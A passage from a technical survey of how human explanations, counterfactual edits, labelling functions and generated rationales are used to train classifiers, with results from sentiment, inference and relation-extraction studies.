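According to the theory, if the words people edit are like x₁, replacing them with random words in the training reviews should reduce accuracy especially in new domains, while replacing the other words should improve it there. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after all the words of one kind were replaced.

| Words replaced in training | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
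|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that people edited | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The edited words clearly mattered more for Yelp, but the predicted improvement from corrupting the other words was tiny for the SVM and did not occur for BERT. The contrast was much weaker with the highlights that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. The SVM lost 16.9 points on Yelp when the highlighted words were replaced and 14.6 when the others were.

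### Relevant words that nobody edited

The results for natural language inference were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT but pretrained on more text. The training set had 8,300 sentence pairs, made up of 1,700 original pairs and their revisions. On MNLI, the collection from different sources, the model did better than one trained on the 1,700 pairs alone, but no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The set with revisions was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

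Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation that the horror review can illustrate. Suppose the editor stops at "A gripping horror film with a clumsy script", which a reader might still accept as positive. Then "clumsy", like "horror", occurs once in each class, so comparing the two versions gives a learner no evidence that "clumsy" is relevant and "horror" isn't.

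In their mathematical model, editing every relevant feature stops the trained model from using the shortcut at all. Editing only some of them also stops it from using the relevant features left unedited. Partial edits therefore give a higher error than no edits when the edited features supply too little of the relevant signal. If the shortcut is as strong as all the relevant features together, the threshold is about 77% of that signal, measured by squared strength.

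Real edits showed the same problem. Joshi and He sorted the revised sentence pairs by the kind of change and trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time, with 1,400 examples each. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On pairs where editors had added or removed a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. Including more kinds of edit without increasing the total number improved accuracy on MNLI. Collecting more edits helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary pairs worked better. With the whole revised set, BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI against 59.7% for ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% against 73.8%.

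The revisions even strengthened one shortcut. Hypotheses containing "no" or "not" were already mostly contradictions, and the revised data increased that share. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, models trained on revisions reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis.

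Film reviews may suit the method better because they are longer. Reversing a review's verdict usually means changing many expressions of opinion, whereas one word can turn an entailment into a contradiction. On cost, Joshi and He cite earlier work on question answering in which edits were worthwhile only if they were much cheaper than new examples, and a later finding that the two cost about the same.

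### Cues spread over half an image

Randomising irrelevant parts has a different weakness, which Heo and colleagues analysed in their comparison with gradient penalties. For an image x with a mask m over its irrelevant region, perturbation training minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + α max_ε ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y)

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, f is the network, α is a weight and ε is a change of limited size. A version that needs less computation averages over random changes instead of searching for the worst one. Heo and colleagues proved, for a simple kind of model, that the remaining effect of the irrelevant feature has an upper limit, which shrinks as the altered copies cover more of the feature's possible values.

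Coverage becomes difficult when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. A linear model trained on copies of these examples, with random noise of variance 1 added to the irrelevant features, gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with ninety. The noise in the ninety features largely cancels out when the model averages them, so the model still relies mostly on them.

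Random changes did much less in Heo and colleagues' test than in Teso and Kersting's, perhaps because Teso and Kersting's program replaced the contents of a 16-pixel patch, whereas Heo and colleagues added noise to the existing pixels of a decoy that covered half the image. On the worst-classified groups, random noise gave 19.5% accuracy for decoy images and 64.5% for diseased leaves, 32 and 14 points less than searching for the worst change. For skin cancer it gave 55.2%, no better than training on labels alone.

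The skin-image results also include a drop in accuracy on cancers, which the worst-group figures don't show. Searching for the worst change raised accuracy on benign lesions without a coloured patch from 55.9% to 65.4%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 71.7%. The gradient penalty lowered it further, to 63.2%.

A fourth test used photographs of six kinds of object, with human-approved masks of the irrelevant regions. Heo and colleagues measured how sensitive the network was to noise in the relevant region compared with the irrelevant one, where a higher score is better. The gradient penalty raised the score from 47.9 to 52.5 but lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Perturbation training reached 58.7 with 93.8% accuracy, and the two methods together reached 65.0 with 94.6%.

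### Edits written by programs

Software can produce edits more cheaply than people, but the text may be unnatural. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton worried that a network might learn to recognise edited reviews and treat them as a separate kind of text. Even when people did the editing, BERT could tell originals from revisions 77% of the time. The 2020 study tried four programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. On Yelp, an SVM trained with their output scored between 67.8% and 81.3%, below the 81.9% it reached with the same number of original reviews and the 85.6% it reached with human revisions. The automatic edits sometimes helped BERT. On a set of tweets, half positive and half negative, two of the programs raised its accuracy from 72.6% to about 79%, but human revisions raised it to 82.8%.

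Later programs did better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes so that the edited reviews would read naturally, and in some settings these reviews were more useful for training than human revisions. In *CREST* (2023), adding valid synthetic edits equal to 4% of a film review collection improved accuracy on every unfamiliar dataset, and by more than human edits did. When the share rose to 85%, accuracy on unfamiliar data began to fall.

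Large language models can now write such edits from a short instruction. The prompt in *SALAD* (2025) specifies which kinds of words affect the label most and instructs the model to change as few of them as possible. For natural language inference, *SALAD* only converts between entailment and contradiction, leaving out the neutral class.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, tested how well three open models from 2024 and 2025 could edit text in six languages. Edits meant to change a sentence's topic changed a multilingual BERT model's prediction 73% to 92% of the time, but edits to inference examples did so only 34% to 51% of the time. Some of these failures may be BERT's, since it can misclassify a correct edit. But the most common fault was copying the original text, and an edit that leaves the meaning unchanged enters the training data with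 a wrong label. Training on the edits had mixed effects on accuracy and robustness, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to such errors. The best current models are well ahead of these three and would probably succeed more often.

A language model can also edit the input when the classifier is already in use. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, consider a model that infers people's occupations from their biographies and relies on gender as a shortcut. An editor model writes one version for each gender, and the program averages the predictions:

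f(x) = Σₛ wₛ · M(τ(x, s))

where τ(x, s) is the biography rewritten with shortcut value s, M is the classifier's prediction and the weights wₛ add up to 1. If the classifier gives a 90% probability of "nurse" with "she" and 50% with "he", equal weights produce 70% whichever pronoun the original contained.

The best weights depend on how often each gender appeared with similar job descriptions in the training data, which the user generally doesn't know. Matton and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights rank the biographies in the best possible order, although the probabilities may be inaccurate. Across two text classification tasks and six language models, a version that chooses between equal and estimated weights outperformed other corrections made at test time. In many cases it came close to models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was balanced. Its users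 have to know what the shortcut is, though, unlike the people who revised film reviews.

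## How can an explanation label data that nobody has read?

A training example must already be labelled before anyone can edit it, whereas labelling functions, the small programs from the first section, need only raw data. But annotators give their reasons in sentences, not code, and a reason that is right for one example can be wrong for the next. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues built BabbleLabble to handle both difficulties (*Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, 2018).

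### From a sentence to a program

One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence from the news implies that two people are married. An annotator read that Joan Ridsdale received a large tax bill "when her husband Gordon died". With Gordon as person 2, the annotator's explanation was "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2".

A parser converts this explanation into a program using 200 rule templates, which replace words with symbols and combine the symbols into larger ones. "Her husband" becomes text to search for, "within three words of" becomes a distance test, and "person 2" stands for the second name in a sentence. The resulting labelling function returns "true" if "her husband" occurs within three words of the second name and otherwise abstains.

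The parser can skip words it doesn't recognise, and it returns every reading the templates allow. Thirty explanations for the marriage task produced 156 candidate functions, only 10% of which matched what the annotators meant.

Two kinds of filter remove most of the others. The semantic filter runs each candidate on the example the annotator was explaining and discards it if it doesn't return the annotator's label. For instance, "right" in "right before person 2" can mean "immediately" or "to the right". A function that uses the second meaning fails if the phrase is to the left of the name. The function about "her husband" passes because Gordon's name comes directly after the phrase.

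The pragmatic filters discard functions that label every example the same way or that duplicate another function. If several readings of one explanation remain, the filters keep the one that labels the fewest examples. For the marriage task, 19 functions passed the filters, and 84% of them were correct readings.

BabbleLabble then runs these functions on thousands of unlabelled sentences. Some sentences get no label, and others get conflicting ones. One annotator, for example, labelled a sentence "false" because it mentioned more than two people and had "actor" or "actress" to the left of one of the names. A sentence about an actress and her husband could therefore get both labels, and the system has to weigh them.

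### Estimating accuracy without labels

BabbleLabble weighs the votes by data programming, a method that Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Data Programming*. They describe each labelling function i by two numbers: βᵢ, the probability that it returns a label at all, and αᵢ, the probability that a label it returns is correct. The simplest version assumes that the two classes are equally common and that, for a given true label, the functions vote independently. The probability of a true label Y together with a set of votes is then

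½ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

where pᵢ is βᵢαᵢ if function i votes for Y, βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if it votes for the other label, and 1 − βᵢ if it abstains.

Suppose three functions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote +, − and −. If the true label is +, the first function is right and the other two are wrong, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true label is −, the product is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The other factors cancel because they are the same in both cases. The probability of + is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority voted −.

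Nobody has labelled these examples, so the accuracies have to come from the votes themselves. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong. In this case, the first function agrees with each of the others on 58% of the examples that both label (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while the two weaker functions agree with each other on 52%. Let cᵢⱼ be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Some algebra shows that cᵢⱼ = (2αᵢ − 1)(2αⱼ − 1), and so

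(2α₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = (0.16 × 0.16)/0.04 = 0.64

This gives α₁ = 0.9, assuming the functions are right more often than wrong. With more functions and many abstentions, there is no such shortcut, so Ratner and colleagues search for the values of α and β that make the observed votes most probable.

The calculation fails badly if the functions aren't independent. If the two weaker functions were copies of each other, they would always agree, and the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100% and the first function's at 58%. This is one reason for removing duplicates. Data programming also lets users declare that two functions are similar, that one corrects or reinforces the other, or that they never apply together. In a task of finding disease names in text, such declarations raised the F-score by 2.3 points.

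The last step is to train an ordinary classifier on the resulting probabilities. An example with a probability of 0.8 for + contributes 0.8 times the loss for + and 0.2 times the loss for −. The classifier can learn from features that no annotator mentioned and label examples on which every function abstains. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, BabbleLabble's classifier gave high weights to "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", although none of these words occurred in the explanations. The classifier's F-score averaged 46.6 out of 100 over three tasks, compared with 42.3 for the weighted votes alone.

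Ratner and colleagues proved that, with a fixed set of functions, adding unlabelled examples reduces the error at the same rate as adding labelled examples does in ordinary training. The proof assumes that an example's other features give no information about its label beyond what the votes give. This is probably only approximately true of BabbleLabble's tasks, because otherwise its classifier should not have been able to improve on well-estimated votes.

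In practice, data programming still outperformed the earlier approach, in which developers put their functions in a fixed order and used the first label that any of them returned. On three tasks of extracting facts from news and scientific papers, with two sets of features for each, it raised the F-score by 0.5 to 4.9 points using the same functions. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes software for the method and a user study with subject-matter experts. Compared with seven hours of labelling by hand, writing functions let the experts build models 2.8 times faster and improved predictive performance by an average of 45.5%.

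### What thirty explanations were worth

Hancock and colleagues compared 30 explanations with increasing numbers of ordinary labels. The table gives F-scores for the marriage task, the task about chemicals and diseases, and a task about which enzymes (kinases) act on which proteins. The two smaller datasets didn't have enough examples to fill every column.

| Training data | Marriages | Diseases | Proteins |
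|---|---|---|---|
| 30 explanations | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 |
| 30 labels | 15.5 | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 |
| 150 labels | 16.4 | 34.4 | 46.8 |
| 300 labels | 17.2 | 37.5 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 labels | 22.8 | 41.9 | 57.6 |
| 3,000 labels | 41.8 | 44.5 | – |
| 10,000 labels | 55.0 | – | – |

Collecting 30 explanations took as long as collecting 60 labels, so the fairest comparison is between those two amounts. The explanations led to scores that were 34 points higher for marriages, 10 for diseases and 5 for proteins. Hancock and colleagues describe the method as 5 to 100 times faster, but those figures compare numbers of explanations and labels, not hours. Measured in time, the speedup is about half as large, or roughly 2.5 times for proteins and more than 50 times for marriages. Ordinary training did better on all three tasks once it had enough labels, which for proteins meant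 300.

Besides the 30 explanations, both methods used separate human-labelled development sets of 773 to 2,796 examples to choose training settings. The disease explanations were English translations of existing Python labelling functions, so they are weaker evidence of what annotators would write unprompted.

The parser's mistakes had little effect. When Hancock and colleagues replaced its output with correct readings prepared by hand, the average F-score rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. Without the filters, it fell to 31.2. A wrong reading that passes both filters is usually close to the right one, and it can be more accurate. One annotator's reason for "true" was that "husband" came right before person 1. The function that matched this reason was only 13.6% accurate, but one that looked for "husband" before person 2 instead was 66.2% accurate. The researchers searched for functions that differed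 from a correct reading in a single element, and found a more accurate one 57% of the time. The search used the test labels, so it isn't a practical way to improve functions, but it shows that even a correctly parsed explanation may be a poor general rule.

### Explanations as features

In *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2017) used each explanation as an extra feature rather than as a function that assigns a label, and the classifier learned how much weight to give it. Online workers wrote 1,030 emails in seven categories, such as meeting requests and reminders, and 235 statements describing the categories. One statement was that "some reminders will have a date and time in the subject". The feature for this statement is 1 for any email with a date and time in its subject line and 0 for the rest.

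Their parser learns along with the classifier, without being given the correct readings. Training alternates between two steps. The program first estimates which statements are true of which emails, favoring estimates that fit the parser's likely readings and help separate the categories. It then adjusts the parser and the classifier to fit those estimates. A misreading such as "the attachment's name contains the word 'usually'" loses probability because it doesn't help separate the categories.

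With ten labelled emails, the average F-score was 0.60, against 0.49 for the best classifier that used only the emails' text. The learned parser found the exact reading for only 30% of the statements, but replacing its readings with correct ones prepared by hand raised the score only to 0.64. Here too, parsing errors hurt classification much less than the parser's accuracy would suggest.

Hancock and colleagues tested explanations as features and as functions on their own three tasks. The average F-score was 37.1 with features and 46.6 with functions. They attribute the gap partly to unlabelled data, which improves only the function method. When the explanations were parsed correctly, the gap shrank to 4.5 points, and features were slightly ahead on the disease task, by 43.8 to 43.2. Features therefore seem to depend more on good parsing.

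The 2017 method ignored words such as "usually" and "always". In *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018) turned these words into probabilities that the classifier should match on unlabelled data, similar to Druck and colleagues' 90% target for "puck". This let them train a classifier with no labelled examples, with results comparable to those of classifiers trained on a small number of labels.

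### Matching a rule approximately

BabbleLabble's functions apply only when their conditions hold exactly. For example, if an annotator explains that a restaurant review is positive because "fair" comes directly before "price", the resulting function abstains on "a fair enough price" and "a reasonable price". In *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019) observe that annotators tend to give specific conditions. Functions based on these conditions are usually right but rarely apply.

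The Neural Execution Tree gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matches an explanation. A small network compares the meaning of each keyword with the words of the sentence, so "reasonable" can partly match "fair". A condition about distance gets a reduced score if the sentence misses it by a little. Conditions about left and right remain strict, because a word is on one side or the other. If p and q are the scores of two conditions, the program combines them by

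p and q = max(p + q − 1, 0)

p or q = min(p + q, 1)

If a sentence scores 0.9 on one condition and 0.8 on another, a rule that requires both conditions gets a score of 0.7, and a rule that requires either gets a score of 1. Each sentence takes the label of the explanation it matches best, and closer matches count for more in training.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two datasets of relations between people or things (TACRED and SemEval) and two of customer opinions. The table gives F-scores. "Exact matches" means the classifier learned only from sentences that exactly satisfied an explanation's conditions.

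| Training data | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurants | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels collected in the same time | 30.4 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 52.0 |
| Exact matches | 41.4 | 58.0 | 71.1 | 56.2 |
| Data programming | 30.8 | 43.9 | 71.2 | 61.5 |
| Neural Execution Tree | 45.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |

Data programming is a weak baseline for the relation datasets, since training directly on the exact matches did much better. Approximate matching added 4 to 7 points over exact matching. Most of this gain came from matching similar words, since requiring exact keywords again lowered scores by 4 to 9 points, while requiring exact distances lowered them by at most 1. On TACRED, 170 explanations were as useful as about 2,500 labels. If an explanation takes twice as long to write as a label, as Wang and colleagues report, the explanations take about a seventh of the time.

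### Learning where a rule applies

A rule can also match sentences it shouldn't. After reading a review that says "I highly recommend this modest priced cellular phone", someone might write the rule that "highly recommend" means positive. That rule mislabels "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service". Data programming estimates one accuracy for the whole rule, so it gives the rule's label the same weight in both sentences.

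Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, estimate separately for each input whether a rule applies. They keep the labelled example that prompted each rule, called its exemplar, and train a second network alongside the classifier. Its output r is the probability that a given rule is right to label a given input. The network learns that r should be 1 for the exemplar and 0 for any labelled example that the rule gets wrong. For the unlabelled examples that a rule matches, the loss is

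−log[1 − r(1 − p)]

where p is the classifier's probability for the label the rule assigns. If r is 0.9 and p is 0.1, the loss is 1.66. Training can reduce it by raising p, so that the classifier accepts the rule's label, or by lowering r, so that the rule no longer applies. With r at 0.1 and p unchanged, the loss is only 0.09.

The largest improvement was in sorting questions into six types, such as questions about people or places. The researchers labelled 68 questions and generalised each into a rule, which took 90 minutes. The rules matched 4,637 of the 4,884 unlabelled questions but were right only 64% of the time. A classifier trained on the 68 labels alone was 72.9% accurate. Adding the rules through data programming lowered accuracy to 72.2%, while the new method raised it to about 84.5%. When the second network blocked doubtful uses of the rules, their precision on the test questions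 rose from 64% to 98%.

Gains over labels alone were smaller on four other datasets, between 0.8 and 4.2 points, and a competing method did better on census records. The exemplars contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Removing the requirement that r be 1 for them lowered accuracy on the questions by only 0.7 points and slightly raised the F-score for detecting spam in text messages. Most of the benefit evidently came from other parts of the training, such as the labelled examples that contradicted a rule.

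### Functions written by language models

By 2021, language models had begun to replace hand-built parsers. In *Teach me how to Label*, Papanikolaou (2021) trained the language model T5 to turn English descriptions into Python labelling functions, though the model reproduced the reference program exactly in only about 5% of cases. Later models routinely write such programs, and they can propose the rules themselves from a description of the task and the possible labels, without an annotator's explanation.

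*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared several such systems on 11 text datasets. One, Alchemist, has a language model write a small set of labelling programs. Another, DataSculpt (from *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?*, 2023), shows the model a few examples in the prompt. The baseline was a small network trained only on a seed set of 18 to 1,800 labelled texts. Alchemist's labels produced a better classifier than this baseline on only four of the 11 datasets, and DataSculpt's on one.

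Lam and colleagues' own system, Expona, matched or beat the baseline on all 11. But only one of its three kinds of function consists of rules written by a language model. The other two are small classifiers that are trained on the seed set and abstain when unsure.

The written rules mostly look for keywords, and many texts don't contain any. One Yelp review complains that a business is closed to the public although its storefront still gives opening hours. No function from Alchemist or DataSculpt covered it, because the functions typically looked for phrases such as "amazing" or "rude staff". A stronger language model helped somewhat, raising Expona's final F-score on film reviews from 0.717 with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to 0.756 with GPT-5. This difference understates the language model's effect, since only the keyword functions changed.

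Weighting the votes of Expona's functions by their estimated accuracies did not reliably help. A simple majority vote led to slightly better classifiers than Snorkel's weighted votes on two of three datasets, and to a worse one on the third (0.561 against 0.602). Expona may have reduced the benefit of weighting by discarding functions that are much less accurate than the best of their kind. If independent functions are equally accurate and the classes are equally common, a weighted vote always gives the same label as a majority vote.

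Comparisons with functions written by people have had mixed results. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) reports promising results on a standard benchmark. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) found that functions written by GPT-4o labelled more examples than human ones but were generally less precise. It concluded that the GPT-4o functions were acceptable given the time saved.

A function that makes mistakes can be read and corrected. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automatically generated function that calls a product review positive if it contains "star" or "stars", and so gets "one star" reviews wrong. The paper's program takes a small set of labelled examples and finds the fewest changes to the functions' votes that would give each example enough votes, most of them correct. It then adds conditions to the functions to produce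 those votes. Here, it made the function return "negative" when the review also contains "one". A few dozen labelled examples can improve the functions considerably.

The alternative is to have the language model read and label every example. Li and colleagues found that advanced models such as GPT-4o do this very accurately, but called the method prohibitively expensive. Its cost grows with the amount of data. Labelling the 96,000 unlabelled news items in one of Lam and colleagues' datasets would mean putting every one through the model, whereas Alchemist's 15 functions for the same dataset can label any number of further items at almost no cost.

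The language model tested in *Stronger Than You Think* labelled poorly when the task needed specialist knowledge, as with legal documents and chemical interactions. Models have improved greatly since then, so direct labelling is probably more accurate on such tasks now.

Some systems combine the two approaches: a language model directs small classifiers, which do most of the labelling. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) reports that this needed over 60% fewer calls to the language model than direct labelling for judging sentiment, and over 70% fewer for detecting toxic comments. It was also more accurate than the same language model alone.

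## Does learning to write human explanations improve a model's answers?

A labelling function uses only the part of an explanation that a program can check, and many explanations have no such part. For example, one annotator explained why an adult who holds a stick can't be walking away empty-handed by writing "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed". A network can still learn from this sentence by learning to write it. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations like this for all 570,000 sentence pairs in SNLI and trained a network to produce both the label and the explanation.

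### The two-part loss

Their network turns the two sentences, x, into a list of numbers. A classifier predicts the label y from that list, and a decoder uses the same list to write the explanation e one word at a time. Training minimises

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

L_label = −log p(y | x)

L_explanation = −Σₜ log p(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, x, y)

The explanation loss is low when the decoder gives a high probability to each word the annotator wrote. It is usually much larger than the label loss because it is a sum over all the words in the explanation. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the label loss is 0.22. If it gives each word of a ten-word explanation a probability of 0.3, the explanation loss is 12.0. The weight α adjusts the balance between the two losses, and a value of 0.6 gave the best validation accuracy.

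This network predicts the label before it generates the explanation. The label of a new pair therefore doesn't depend on the explanation, and any benefit has to come from the weights that the classifier and the decoder share. A network can also generate the explanation first and predict the label from it alone, p(e | x) · p(y | e), or pass the explanation to a second model that also takes the original input, p(e | x) · p(y | x, e). In these arrangements the explanation can directly improve the prediction if it is good, but can lead to a wrong label if it is bad.

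### Half a million explanations

Camburu and colleagues' network classified 83.96% of the test pairs correctly when trained to answer before explaining, compared with 84.01% when trained on labels alone. Training it to explain first lowered accuracy to 81.6%, or 81.7% with attention. The weak point was the explanations the network wrote, since a classifier that read only the human explanations recovered the label 96.8% of the time.

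The researchers also graded the network's explanations for the first 100 test pairs. About 35% were correct when the network answered first and had the right label, and about 64% when it explained first with attention. Automatic scoring did not help, because BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts, scored the answer-first network (22.4) almost the same as a human annotator (22.5). *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) also calls automatic evaluation on e-SNLI unreliable, because people word their explanations so differently.

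There were small signs of a benefit outside SNLI. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 57.2%, while a control network that learned to reproduce its input sentences instead of explaining the label scored 55.4%. When the researchers reused the networks' sentence representations for ten other tasks, training on explanations gave significantly better results on four and worse results on one. The control was better on two and worse on six. Writing explanations therefore taught the network something that writing text in general did not, though not enough to improve its answers on SNLI.

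### A gain that did not last

The most encouraging early result came from common-sense questions. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the CoS-E explanations for a multiple-choice dataset in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

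Rajani and colleagues trained GPT, an early language model, to write an explanation from the question and the choices. BERT then read the question and the explanation and chose an answer. They also tried giving BERT the human explanations during training only. During the project, the dataset's creators released a harder version with five choices per question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

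| Training | Three choices (validation) | Five choices (test) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no explanations | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Human explanations in training only | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT's explanations in training and testing | 72.6 | 55.7 |

GPT's explanations raised accuracy by almost nine points with three answer choices but lowered it by one point with five. In many of the errors on the harder five-choice version, the explanation contained the right answer but BERT predicted another. Accuracy also fell with explanations on two other datasets, by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

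In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues tried the same setup on the three-choice questions with GPT-2 and BERT. BERT alone reached 67.9%, four points above the earlier baseline, but adding the generated explanations lowered this to 63.2%. Hase and Bansal concluded in 2021 that methods of this kind "have not produced sustained improvements in model accuracy".

### Answer and explanation as one text

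*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) simplified the method by using T5, a pretrained model that takes text as input and produces text as output. If the input begins with "explain sentiment:", the model learns to write a label followed by an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", it writes only the label. The same model can therefore train on examples with and without explanations.

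The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.3% on e-SNLI, compared with a previous best of 91.6%, and 99.0% on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated, compared with a previous best of 92.2%. The earlier results came from different models, so these gains don't measure the effect of explanations. In a direct comparison on MultiRC, T5 had an F-score of 87.6 without explanations and 86.6 with them.

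A better test was to remove most of the explanations from the training data and keep all the labels. Accuracy on e-SNLI and CoS-E stayed roughly the same, even with only 100 explanations left. Those 100 were enough for T5 to write e-SNLI explanations with a higher BLEU score than Camburu and colleagues' network achieved with the full set, so T5 evidently needed to learn little more than the format.

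The quality of CoS-E may be part of the problem. One question asks what a girl thinks boys have. The answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Raters judged that only 16% of a sample of the human explanations supported the answer, compared with 30% of the model's. But poor data can't account for the results on e-SNLI, where 78% of the human explanations were judged to support the answer.

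Hase and colleagues compared several designs using the same small version of T5. The SNLI figures come from models trained on a tenth of the data, and the CoS-E figures are for the three-choice validation questions.

| Design | SNLI (%) | CoS-E (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| One model, answer first | 88.0 | 69.0 |
| One model, explanation written without the answer | 88.4 | 69.3 |
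| Explanation passed to a second model | 87.7 | 66.7 |
| One explanation per possible answer, passed to a second model | 87.7 | 68.8 |

None of the differences from the labels-only baseline was statistically significant. With all the SNLI training data, the two one-model designs scored 91.1% and 91.2%, against 91.0% for the baseline. The SNLI results rule out all but a very small effect. The CoS-E results are less conclusive because each figure has a margin of error of about three points.

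### When the explanation gives away the label

In one e-SNLI example, the premise is that a man of the cloth puts a black substance on another man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The label is "neutral", and the annotator explained, "You can not infer they are at church." A reader can tell the label from this sentence without seeing the premise, but the sentence gives no reason for the label. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak the label in this way about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E.

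A good explanation often makes the answer obvious, so leakage isn't always a fault. "A girl is not a boy" both reveals a contradiction and explains it. But a network can reduce its explanation loss by learning which phrases go with each label, which teaches it nothing beyond the label itself. Hase and colleagues suspect this is one reason models have trouble learning from human explanations.

Leakage also distorts the evaluation of a model's own explanations. One common test is simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's output after reading its explanation. A model could pass by writing "the answer is neutral" every time. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) limits this effect. The observer, itself a T5 model, predicts each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. LAS is then calculated in three steps:

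1. Put an explanation in the leaking group if the observer can predict the output from it alone, and in the non-leaking group otherwise.
2. In each group, subtract the observer's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
3. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The observer is right on all 90 of those with the explanation and on 72 without it, a difference of 20 points. On the other ten, it is right five times with the explanation and six times without it, a difference of −10 points. LAS is the unweighted average of these two differences, 5 points, while the improvement across all 100 is 17 points. The correction for leakage is only partial because the leaking group still has half the weight in the average.

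With explanations from the answer-first T5 model, the observer predicted 99.97% of the outputs on SNLI, but LAS was only 4.3. Human explanations also scored 4.3 on SNLI, and 14.7 on CoS-E. When the model wrote its explanation without the answer, LAS on SNLI was −15.8, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the observer. But the scores depend heavily on the observer. With RoBERTa as the observer instead of T5, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell to −1.1.

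### Learning a pattern from a few pictures

Language has helped more when a model must learn a new concept from very few examples. In *Learning with Latent Language* (2017), Andreas, Klein and Levine showed a network four images that shared a pattern, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and had it predict whether a fifth image fit the pattern. They trained the network on 9,000 such problems with descriptions of the pattern, then tested it on problems without descriptions.

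The system built by Andreas and colleagues writes several possible descriptions of four images, keeps the one that fits them best, and checks whether a fifth image matches it. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for a network that compared the images directly. In another task, the system saw five words changed according to a rule and had to apply the rule to a sixth. It succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 62% for the network without descriptions. But when Andreas and colleagues used the descriptions only as an extra training target, accuracy was 64% on the images and 59% on the words, no better than without them.

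Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, successfully used descriptions as an auxiliary training target. Their network averages the representations of a class's example images into a prototype and compares each new image with it. During training, a decoder also learns to generate the class's description from the prototype. The loss is the classification loss plus λ times the description loss, and the researchers discard the decoder after training. They tested the method on a larger set of the shape problems and on photographs of birds, where the network was given one photograph of each of five unfamiliar species and had to classify other photographs of those species.

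| Accuracy (%) | Shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6 | 58.0 |
| Andreas and colleagues' system | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| Descriptions as auxiliary target | 67.3 | 61.2 |

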